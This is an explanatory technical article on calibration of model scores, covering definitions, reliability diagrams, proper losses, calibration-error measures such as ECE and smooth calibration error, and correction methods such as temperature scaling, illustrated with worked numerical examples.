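# Calibration in classification, ranking, unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning, and the calibration of implicit rewards

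## What does it mean for a score to be calibrated?

In statistics and machine learning, a model is calibrated if the numbers it gives match the quantities they are supposed to match. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when it forecasts an 80% chance of rain, and a spam filter is calibrated if 70% of the emails it scores at 0.7 are spam. The idea began with yes/no forecasts like these, and researchers have since extended it to other kinds of model. Search and advertising systems score items in order to rank them, and some of those scores have to match a click rate. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, an estimate of how good a situation is should match the average total reward that follows. Unsupervised learning, which uses no labelled examples, has its own versions of calibration. Since 2024 researchers have also applied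 the term to implicit rewards, which are the rewards implied by the probabilities of a language model trained on human preferences.

In all of these settings, the score is the number a model gives to an item, class, state or response. The target is the quantity the score should match, which may be an outcome frequency, a graded label or a total reward.

### The definition

Write S for the score and Y for the target. The score is calibrated if

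E[Y | S] = S.

A score is calibrated if, among all the cases that received the same score, the average of the target Y equals that score. For a yes/no event, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so the average of Y is the frequency of the event. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a well-calibrated forecaster as one whose predictions people can accept "at face value".

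The definition applies to groups of cases, not to single cases. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, quote the UK Met Office's explanation to the public that if the forecast gave an 80% chance of rain and your garden stayed dry, the forecast wasn't wrong. Only the outcomes of many days with an 80% forecast can show that such forecasts are miscalibrated.

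Calibration also requires more than a correct overall average. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calls this weaker condition, E[S] = E[Y], "global balance". A model can meet it even if its high scores are too high and its low scores too low, as long as the errors cancel.

A calibrated probability can be used directly to make decisions. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of a person who incurs a loss of 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for being caught in the rain without one. If the person knows the true probability of rain, they should carry the umbrella whenever it is at least 0.1. If they have only a calibrated forecast, the same rule is still the best one, and its expected loss equals the loss calculated from the forecast. If the forecast is uncalibrated, the best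 threshold could be anywhere.

### The reliability diagram

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, with the score on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis. Since few cases share exactly the same score, each point represents a bin of cases with similar scores, such as 0 to 10%, and is placed at the bin's average score and observed frequency. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Scores were too high in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and too low in bins whose points fall above it. An overconfident model, whose scores are too extreme, has points above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

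Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. It rained after 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29%, or 23% of the time, which is about right. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were too low. The forecasts in the seventies were also too low, with rain 86% of the time, though there were only seven of them. Wider bins would give steadier frequencies but less detail, and with only two bins most of the pattern disappears. Combining the gaps between forecasts and frequencies into one reliable number is a separate problem, for which there are several competing estimators.

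### Logits, losses and properness

Many classifiers do not compute probabilities directly. A neural network typically outputs raw numbers called logits. More strictly, the logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit z back into a probability. For several classes, softmax gives class i the probability e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes j. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

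To judge probabilities against outcomes one needs a loss, a number that is lower for better forecasts. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A score of 0.5 costs ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whatever happens, while a score of 0.9 costs 0.105 nats if the event happens and 2.303 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference (S − Y)², averaged over cases. (Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for both outcomes, so its values are twice as large.)

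Both are proper losses, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score of reporting s is (s − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at s = q because only the first term depends on s. Many reasonable-looking losses are not proper. Under the absolute difference |S − Y|, with a true probability of 0.7, the expected loss of reporting s is 0.7 − 0.4s, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty and reporting 1.

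### Calibration and refinement

A proper loss measures more than calibration. Suppose half of all cases are positive. Predictor A gives every case a score of 0.5. Predictor B gives 0.9 to half of the cases, of which 70% are positive, and 0.1 to the other half, of which 30% are positive.

Predictor A is calibrated, since exactly half of the cases it scores 0.5 are positive, but it is useless because it gives every case the same score. Predictor B is overconfident, but its scores help separate positive cases from negative ones. The Brier score does not distinguish the two predictors, because A gets 0.25 on every case and B averages 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

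Replacing B's scores of 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.3 recalibrates it and lowers its Brier score to 0.21. The 0.04 drop is B's calibration error, here the average squared gap between each score and the true rate among the cases that received it. The remaining 0.21 is its refinement error, which changing the two groups' scores cannot remove.

| | A: always 0.5 | B: 0.9 or 0.1 | B after recalibration: 0.7 or 0.3 |
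|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Calibration error (Brier) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Refinement error (Brier) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Log loss, in nats | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

The split holds in general. Let C = E[Y | S], the average target among cases with the same score. Then

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Y)²].

The cross term vanishes because S and C are constant within a group of equal scores, and Y − C averages to zero there. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain the two parts with a forecaster who sorts days into bins and writes a label on each bin. Calibration error comes from wrong labels, and refinement error comes from bins that mix different kinds of day.

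Log loss splits in the same way. Of B's 0.765 nats, 0.154 are calibration error and 0.611 are refinement error. A and B have the same Brier score, but B has a worse log loss because log loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. Two proper losses can therefore rank two predictors differently, and a good value on either loss doesn't prove that a predictor is calibrated. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) likewise describes Brier score and log loss as measures of the overall quality of probabilities, of which calibration is one part.

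Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split refinement error into the information a score discards and the uncertainty that would remain even if every available feature were used. Suppose the features reveal only which half a case belongs to. The unavoidable part is then 0.21 for both predictors, and each loses a further 0.04. B loses it because it separates the two groups but assigns them the wrong probabilities, which recalibration can correct. A loses it because it gives both groups the same score, and recalibration can't separate them because any function of a constant is constant.

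A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. A 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra shows that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Citing this theorem, Foster and Hart conclude that expertise should be tested with the Brier score. They also show that a forecaster can gain calibration without giving up expertise, day by day, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, whatever the weather.

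Averaging calibrated forecasts can destroy their calibration while preserving refinement. Foster and Hart imagine weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on wet days and 0% on dry days, another gives 50% every day, and both are calibrated. Their average is 75% on wet days and 25% on dry days. These forecasts still separate the days perfectly, but it always rains when the forecast is 75% and never when it is 25%, which gives a calibration error of 1/16. DeGroot and Fienberg had used the same pairing of an infallible forecaster and a constant one to show that an average of calibrated forecasts need not be calibrated.

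### Where the idea comes from

Most of this comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the squared-error score and warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to judge how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 100%. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) split the score into uncertainty, reliability (the meteorologists' name for calibration) and resolution, with Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. For predictor B that is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25, and the last two terms make up the refinement error. Siegert,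 in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, later showed that the reliability term is the score before recalibration minus the score after it. DeGroot and Fienberg gave the theory its general form. They called one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first's forecasts could reproduce the second's. A forecaster who always announces the long-run average is the least refined, and one who always correctly announces 0 or 1 is the most refined. They also proved that the overall score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part under every proper scoring rule.

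### Calibration on average and calibration of each item

A calibrated score can still have large errors on individual cases. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one with a true rate of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it differs from the true rate by 0.4 in every case.

Research on ranking uses a stricter notion. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, define a scoring function as scale calibrated if there is one monotonic function f such that, for every item i,

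f(sᵢ) = E[Yᵢ | x],

where sᵢ is the item's score, Yᵢ its label, and x the features of the items under consideration. The function f may be the identity, in which case the score itself equals the expected label, or it may be a sigmoid that turns a raw score into a click probability. What matters is that the same f, taken here as increasing, serves for all items. If the condition holds, then f(S) is also calibrated in the ordinary sense, because averaging over items with equal scores cannot break an equality that holds for each of them. The converse fails, as the constant 0.5 shows.

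Some authors use the term more loosely. In *Explain then Rank*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use "scale calibration" to extend calibration to targets that are not probabilities, such as the time a reader spends on a document or a relevance grade from 0 to 3. Yan and colleagues' formula changes both the target and how much has to be right.

The stricter notion is much harder to check because, as Gopalan and Hu point out, nobody ever sees the true probability for a case, only its label, which is 0 or 1. An analyst can estimate the average target of a thousand cases that share a score, but can't estimate the true probability for a single email from its one label. Checking an item's own score requires either repeated labels for the same item, as when thousands of people see the same advertisement, or a known target, such as a reward that an experimenter wrote down.

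### Four questions to put to any use of the word

A claim that a model is "calibrated" is incomplete until it answers four questions.

- What does the model score? It may be an event, an item in a list, a state in a game or a response to a prompt. Even within classification the answer varies. Silva Filho and colleagues complain that some work checks only the probability of the class the model finds most likely, and that later authors do not always notice how much weaker this is than checking the whole set of probabilities.
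- What is the target? A score that matches click rates need not match relevance, since people click on things that turn out to be useless. A score with no stated target cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated at all.
- Which cases does the average run over? Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster can give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%, without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different set of days. They also describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for the whole population and miscalibrated for a small group of patients with a certain medical history. A doctor treating that group should not rely on it.
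- Can anyone observe the target? With rain it takes a day. With a single item's expected label it may be impossible, and a comparison between two responses shows which one a person prefers without showing what either is worth.

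## How is a classifier's calibration measured?

Real classifiers are rarely perfectly calibrated, so people measure how large the error is. To do this, they have to choose which of the classifier's probabilities to check and how to combine the gaps between those probabilities and the observed frequencies into one number.

### Which probabilities to check

A classifier with two classes needs only one score per case, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. With three or more classes it gives a whole list of probabilities, and Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, distinguishes three definitions of calibration:

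- Top-class calibration, also called confidence calibration, covers only the highest probability in each list. When that probability is 0.8, the class it belongs to should be correct 80% of the time.
- Classwise calibration covers each class separately. Among all cases where class k gets a probability of 0.3, 30% should belong to class k.
- Full multiclass calibration covers the whole list at once. Among the cases that get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes, those classes should occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

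Suppose a forecaster gives sun 0.6, rain 0.3 and snow 0.1 every day, and 60% of days are sunny, 10% rainy and 30% snowy. The forecaster passes the top-class test, since sun always has the highest probability and that probability is right. The forecaster fails both the classwise and the full test because the other two probabilities are wrong, which would mislead someone deciding whether to buy snow tyres.

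Even classwise calibration doesn't guarantee full calibration. In the next example, a forecaster assigns the same three probabilities to three classes in all six possible orders, equally often.

| Forecast for sun, rain, snow | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
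| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

In every row, the top class is right 60% of the time. Each class is also calibrated on its own. For example, snow gets a probability of 0.1 in the first and fifth rows, and it snows on 0% and 20% of those days, or 10% on average. But it never snows on the days in the first row, so the full list of probabilities is not calibrated.

Full calibration is hard to check because there are so many possible lists of probabilities. Lane rejects sorting whole lists into bins as impractical because most bins would be empty or nearly so. Most studies report top-class calibration, which is also the only kind that can be checked when only a classifier's highest probability is available. Top-class and classwise calibration both reduce to yes/no events ("the top class is correct", "the case belongs to class k"), so the measures below are all for a single yes/no event.

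### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average vertical distance between the points of a reliability diagram and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − s̄_b|,

where N is the number of cases, n_b the number in bin b, ȳ_b the fraction of them that are positive and s̄_b their average score. Here is a calculation for 100 cases.

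| Bin | Cases | Average score | Fraction positive | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, 0.15. Classwise ECE repeats the ECE calculation for each class and averages the results.

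The ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. If we merge the four bins into two, the lower one has 60 cases with an average score of 0.20, of which 12 are positive, and the upper one has 40 cases with an average score of 0.75, of which 30 are positive. Both gaps are now 0, and so is the ECE. Scores that are too low and scores that are too high cancel when they share a bin, so merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

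Very narrow bins don't solve this, because chance produces gaps too. A hundred tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads, and since ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance gaps do not cancel. With 1,000 test cases spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.03, so an ECE of 0.03 on such a test is no evidence of miscalibration. With 100 bins, the expected ECE is about 0.10. The chance part shrinks as the test set grows, which is why Lane warns against comparing ECEs from test sets of different sizes. One can estimate it by drawing new outcomes at random, using the model's scores as the true probabilities, and recalculating the ECE many times. If the real ECE is no larger than the simulated ones, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

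Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, work out how many bins balance the error from rounding scores against the error from chance. With m equal-width bins and T test cases, the rounding error is of order 1/m and the chance error is of order √(m/T). The two balance when m is roughly the cube root of T, which suggests about 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 100 for a million. The total error then shrinks only as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

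Lane lists other faults of ECE. Some bins may hold very few cases. For example, if an image classifier's highest probability is almost never low, the low-probability bins will be nearly empty. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this and have less statistical bias, but some of them can be very wide. ECE is also insensitive to errors in small probabilities. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.001 and it happens 1% of the time, the model is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009.

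*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) handles finite data more cautiously, giving upper bounds on the calibration error instead of a single estimate from bins. The bounds hold if the true frequency does not swing up and down too much as the score rises.

### The distance from calibration

One might hope that these are only problems of estimation, which enough data would solve. But ECE has a fault even when there is unlimited data and no binning. Exact ECE is

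E[ |E[Y | S] − S| ],

the average gap between each score and the frequency among cases with exactly that score.

If one positive and one negative case are equally common and both have a score of 0.5, exact ECE is 0, because half of the cases with that score are positive. If the positive case's score then falls to 0.499 and the negative case's rises to 0.501, each score belongs to only one kind of case. Each score now differs from its fraction of positives by 0.501, so exact ECE jumps to 0.501. Binned ECE for the new scores depends on the number of bins. It is 0 with eleven equal bins, because both scores fall in the middle bin, and 0.501 with ten, because they fall on opposite sides of the boundary at 0.5.

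Błasiok and colleagues point out that a neural network is likely to give a slightly different score to every input, so exact ECE could greatly overstate how miscalibrated a real network is. They propose a different starting point, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the predictor perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = min over calibrated predictors g of E|f(x) − g(x)|.

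In the example, moving both scores back to 0.5 gives a calibrated predictor. Each score moves by 0.001, so the distance is 0.001. (The only other calibrated predictor gives the positive case 1 and the negative case 0, and is much further away.)

Scores and outcomes alone do not determine this distance. Suppose half of all cases score 0.375 and the other half 0.625, and half the cases in each group are positive. If the cases within each group are otherwise identical, the nearest calibrated predictor gives every case 0.5, and the distance is 0.125. The scores and outcomes would be the same if a fifth of the lower group were certain to be positive and the rest had a true rate of 0.375, while a fifth of the upper group were certain to be negative and the rest had a true rate of 0.625. Moving only the certain cases to 0.5 would then produce a calibrated predictor, so the distance would be at most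 0.025. Gopalan and Hu use a general version of this example to show how much uncertainty about the distance remains when only scores and outcomes are known.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower and an upper distance, the smallest and largest distances that fit the observed scores and outcomes. They prove that the upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower one, and that no measure based only on scores and outcomes can fundamentally improve on this square-root relationship.

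### Smooth calibration error

The lower distance has a close substitute that is easy to calculate, which Kakade and Foster had introduced in 2008 for other reasons. This is the smooth calibration error:

smCE = sup over w of E[w(S) · (Y − S)],

where w gives each score a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two scores may differ by no more than the scores themselves do. Functions that meet the second condition are called 1-Lipschitz.

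Without that condition, the best choice of w would be +1 wherever scores are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, and the result would be exact ECE. The condition gives neighbouring scores nearly the same weight, so opposite errors there almost cancel. In the example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002. The smooth calibration error is therefore ½ × 0.501 × 0.002, or about 0.0005, while exact ECE is 0.501.

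Błasiok and colleagues proved that the smooth calibration error is always between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance. It bounds the true distance much more loosely. An error of 0.0005 guarantees only that the true distance is between 0.00025 and about 0.13. In the example, the true distance is near the bottom of that range, but one generally couldn't tell this from the scores and outcomes. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) gave a simpler proof of the factor of two. They also showed that estimating the upper distance more accurately can require more test cases as the number of distinct scores grows.

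The smooth calibration error is practical to compute as a linear program, which Futami and Nitanda (2025) describe in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*. Each test case gets a weight between −1 and 1, no two weights may differ by more than their scores do, and the program finds the weights that maximize the average of weight times (outcome − score). With n test cases, the estimate is off by order 1/√n, which is better than binned ECE achieves. A smooth adjustment to the scores could lower the Brier score by at least the square of the smooth calibration error and at most twice that error.

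Users who prefer bins can add the width of the widest bin to the binned ECE. Błasiok and colleagues show that this sum is always at least as large as the distance from calibration. For the table of 100 cases, it is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 with four bins and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 with two, so merging the bins no longer makes the model look perfect. These bounds are loose, but more data would allow narrower bins. Błasiok and colleagues also recommend the Laplace kernel calibration error, which multiplies the errors of every pair of cases and gives more weight to pairs with similar scores. The choice of weighting matters because the more familiar Gaussian kernel can give almost no error for a predictor that is far from calibrated.

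### Calibration as indistinguishability

Gopalan and Hu's 2025 survey puts ECE and the smooth calibration error in one framework, which compares real outcomes with simulated ones. Each simulated outcome is drawn at random, with the score as its probability of being positive. The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when pairs of score and real outcome have the same distribution as pairs of score and simulated outcome, so no test that uses only scores and outcomes can distinguish the two. A calibration measure quantifies how well some set of tests can distinguish them.

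If every test is allowed, the result is exact ECE, which equals the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of pairs). In the example, a test can check whether low scores go with positive outcomes and high scores with negative ones. This is always the case in reality, but only 49.9% of the time in the simulation. Total variation takes no account of how close 0.499 and 0.501 are.

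Allowing only 1-Lipschitz tests gives the smooth calibration error, which is within a factor of two of the earth mover's distance. That distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability a short distance takes little work. The two measures give different results for the example because a difference of 0.002 between scores matters for only one of them.

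### What a decision maker can rely on

Forecasts with a small smooth calibration error can still lead to bad decisions. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, all of which stay dry, and 49.99% on the other half, all of which are wet. The smooth calibration error is tiny, but a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

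Calibration can be measured by how much such people lose by trusting the scores. The calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the difference between the payoff from the best possible rule for acting on the scores and the payoff from trusting them. It takes the largest such difference over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Here the loss is 1, the maximum, because reversing the umbrella rule would raise the payoff from 0 to 1.

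Gopalan and Hu show that the decision loss is at most twice the exact ECE and at least its square, and that both extremes can occur. A small ECE therefore guarantees a small loss for every decision maker, but a large ECE may do little harm. Suppose every case gets a score of 0.5 and the true rate is 0.55. ECE is 0.05, and someone whose threshold is 0.5 can lose 0.10. If the scores are instead spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high, ECE is still 0.05, but the decision loss is below 0.003. Whatever the person's threshold, only the few scores just above it lead to a wrong choice, and in those cases the two options are almost equally good.

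A small smooth calibration error limits the loss from acting on a predictor's scores only if the decision maker first adds random noise to each score. For a predictor at distance ε from calibration, the noise Hartline and colleagues add reduces both ECE and the decision loss to the order of √ε, and no method that adjusts each score separately can guarantee better. Noise of size σ distorts the scores by about σ and leaves miscalibration of about ε/σ. The sum of these two errors is smallest when σ is about √ε, which gives the √ε bound.

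With noise of about 1 percentage point, the umbrella carrier is right on nearly half the days, about as often as with a constant forecast of 50%. Without noise, the carrier is never right, even though the original forecasts contain enough information to be right every day. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that the noisy scores do nearly as well as any relabelling of them. They use an example like the umbrella one to show that the same guarantee fails against relabellings of the original scores.

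Bairaktari and colleagues show that measuring the decision loss directly has the same problem as exact ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor gives scores spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample every score is different, so someone who already knew the outcomes could match each score to its single outcome. The decision loss calculated from the sample is then at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true loss is 0. They conclude that no measure can both protect everyone who acts on the exact scores and be estimated reliably from a sample.

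One solution is for decision makers to round each score to a grid before acting on it. A new measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, then bounds how much they can lose. Its sampling error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of samples, and in most experimental settings it varied least from sample to sample. An earlier alternative, the cutoff calibration error, needs no rounding but protects only against relabellings that preserve the order of the scores. In the experiments, it stopped tracking the decision loss when the best relabelling changed that order. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and argues that it can be estimated from samples while still giving guarantees for decisions.

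A calibration measure can also reward a predictor for misreporting its probabilities. When every score in a sample is different, exact ECE is the average of |S − Y|, the improper loss that rewards scores near 0 or 1. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) therefore also requires a measure to be truthful, meaning that reporting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value, as with a proper loss.

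### Choosing a measure

Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, and about ten new ones a year since a 2017 paper on miscalibrated neural networks revived interest in the subject. Most users need only a few.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a model with published results | Binned top-class ECE | Needs the same bins and a test set of the same size |
| Checking the less likely classes | Classwise ECE | With many classes, thousands of near-zero probabilities can swamp the errors that matter |
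| Showing that scores are close to calibrated | Smooth calibration error, or binned ECE plus bin width | Does not protect people who act on exact scores |
| Supporting many decisions with unknown costs | Soft-binned calibration decision loss | Users must round the scores before acting |
| Supporting one decision with known costs | The payoff lost in that decision by trusting the scores | May not hold for other decisions |
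| Finding the worst errors in a safety-critical system | Maximum calibration error | One bin with few cases can determine the result |
| Judging the probabilities as a whole | Brier score or log loss | Combines calibration with refinement |

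## How are a classifier's probabilities corrected?

Some classifiers need little correction because training on a proper loss already makes them nearly calibrated. The usual remedy for the others is post-hoc calibration, which leaves the trained model unchanged and uses held-out data to fit a function that maps its scores to better-calibrated probabilities.

### Why training can calibrate a model by itself

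A proper loss is lowest for the true probabilities, but no real classifier reaches them, so this alone doesn't explain why an imperfect model should be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a much weaker condition is enough. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its scores would lower its expected loss. For example, if only 70% of the emails scored 0.9 are spam, changing every 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the loss. No such change helps once every score equals the fraction of spam among the emails that received it.

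This condition is a form of local optimality. The loss may be far from its minimum, as long as simple adjustments to the outputs cannot lower it. For approximate calibration, it is enough to consider adjustments where the changes to any two scores differ by no more than the scores themselves do.

The best gentle adjustment to a model's scores lowers its Brier score by at least the square of its smooth calibration error. To see why, suppose the smooth calibration error is e, and w is the weighting that attains it, so that w(S)(Y − S) averages e for score S and outcome Y. Replacing each S with S + e·w(S) changes the Brier score, which is the average squared error, by −2e² + e²·E[w(S)²]. Since w(S) lies between −1 and 1, the Brier score falls by at least e². So if no gentle adjustment can lower a model's Brier score by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

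Whether training achieves this depends on the kind of model. Relabelling the leaves of a decision tree gives another decision tree, so a training method that finds the best labels has already made every useful adjustment. Training a logistic regression can miss useful adjustments because the model can only fit a single S-shaped curve. Suppose half of all cases are negative and half are positive, with a feature x spread evenly between −3 and 1 in the negative cases and between −1 and 3 in the positive ones. The true probability of a positive is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The logistic curve with the lowest log loss rises from about 0.19 at x = −1 to about 0.81 at x = 1, although the true probability is 0.5 throughout that range. Flattening the middle of the curve would lower the loss, but the result would no longer be a logistic regression.

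A deep neural network can make a gentle adjustment with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues prove that if training minimizes the Brier score plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity, and a gentle adjustment adds at most one unit, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. They offer this only as a heuristic explanation for real networks, which are trained without such an explicit penalty.

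The account also requires a low loss on new data, not just on the training data. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Newer models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal, which may be why many of them are well calibrated without any correction. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, note that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning both make their calibration worse.

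### The overconfident networks of 2017

Interest in correcting neural networks' probabilities grew quickly after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The paper compared LeNet, a five-layer network of a type from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its top-class ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. Most of the other networks tested, on images and text, had an ECE between 4 and 10%.

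Calibration was worse in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalization (rescaling a network's internal values to speed up training), or used less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues did not claim that these changes caused the problem, but they found a likely mechanism in the training curves. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss by making its probabilities more extreme. Late in the ResNet's training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss rose, so its probabilities were getting worse even as it became more accurate.

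They recommended temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one fitted number. It cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and on most of the image datasets it did better than methods with many more parameters. It takes a fraction of a second to fit, needs about one line of code and leaves accuracy unchanged, which helps explain why it spread so quickly. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test whether yes/no forecasts were calibrated.

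### Methods for two classes

In the formulas below, p is the original score, z = ln(p/(1 − p)) is its logit, and σ is the sigmoid function. Binning and isotonic regression minimize squared error on the calibration set, and the other methods minimize log loss.

Histogram binning groups the calibration cases into bins by score and replaces each score with the fraction of positives in its bin. In the earlier ECE example with 100 cases, the scores in the four bins would become 0.15, 0.30, 0.75 and 0.75. This would reduce the ECE on those cases to 0, but it would erase the difference between scores near 0.6 and scores near 0.9. The new values are also uncertain, since a fraction of 0.75 based on 20 cases has a standard error of about 0.10.

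Isotonic regression sets its bins from the data by finding the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. If cases scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1, the middle two are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both 0.5. The corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, warn that isotonic regression overfits small datasets. In this example, a single positive case changes a score of 0.8 to 1, and if a later case scored 0.8 is negative, the log loss is infinite. Centred isotonic regression assigns each fitted value to the middle of its step and draws straight lines between these points, which here gives corrected scores of 0.33 for 0.4 and 0.67 for 0.6.

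Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, σ(az + b), to a classifier's raw scores z. John Platt designed it for support vector machines, whose raw outputs are distances rather than probabilities. Some software applies the same curve directly to probabilities, as σ(ap + b), which works much less well. Silva Filho and colleagues show that such a curve can correct underconfident scores but fits overconfident ones badly. It can also make a calibrated model worse, because no choice of a and b leaves every score unchanged. With a = 6 and b = −3, for example, 0.5 stays at 0.5, but 0.25 becomes 0.18 and 0 becomes 0.05. When the curve is applied to logits, setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves a calibrated model's probabilities unchanged.

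Beta calibration adds a third parameter:

σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c).

When a = b, this is Platt scaling on logits. Otherwise, it can correct high scores more strongly than low ones, or the reverse. Quadratic scaling, σ(az² + bz + c), also has three parameters, but because a parabola changes direction, it can put the most extreme scores in the wrong order.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, the temperature T. With two classes, the corrected score is σ(z/T). A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1.

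Predictor B from the first section gives a score of 0.9 to cases that are positive 70% of the time. The logit of 0.9 is 2.197 and the logit of 0.7 is 0.847, so the temperature that turns 0.9 into 0.7 is 2.197/0.847, or about 2.59. By symmetry, the same temperature turns B's scores of 0.1 into 0.3, which is also correct. It would also turn 0.99 into 0.85 and 0.6 into 0.54, whether or not those scores needed correcting.

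Mattei and Loureiro show that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so the best temperature T is easy to find. At that temperature, the average log loss equals the expected loss if the corrected probabilities were true. If B's original scores were true, its log loss would be 0.325 nats, but it is actually 0.765. At a temperature of 2.59, the expected and actual losses are both 0.611.

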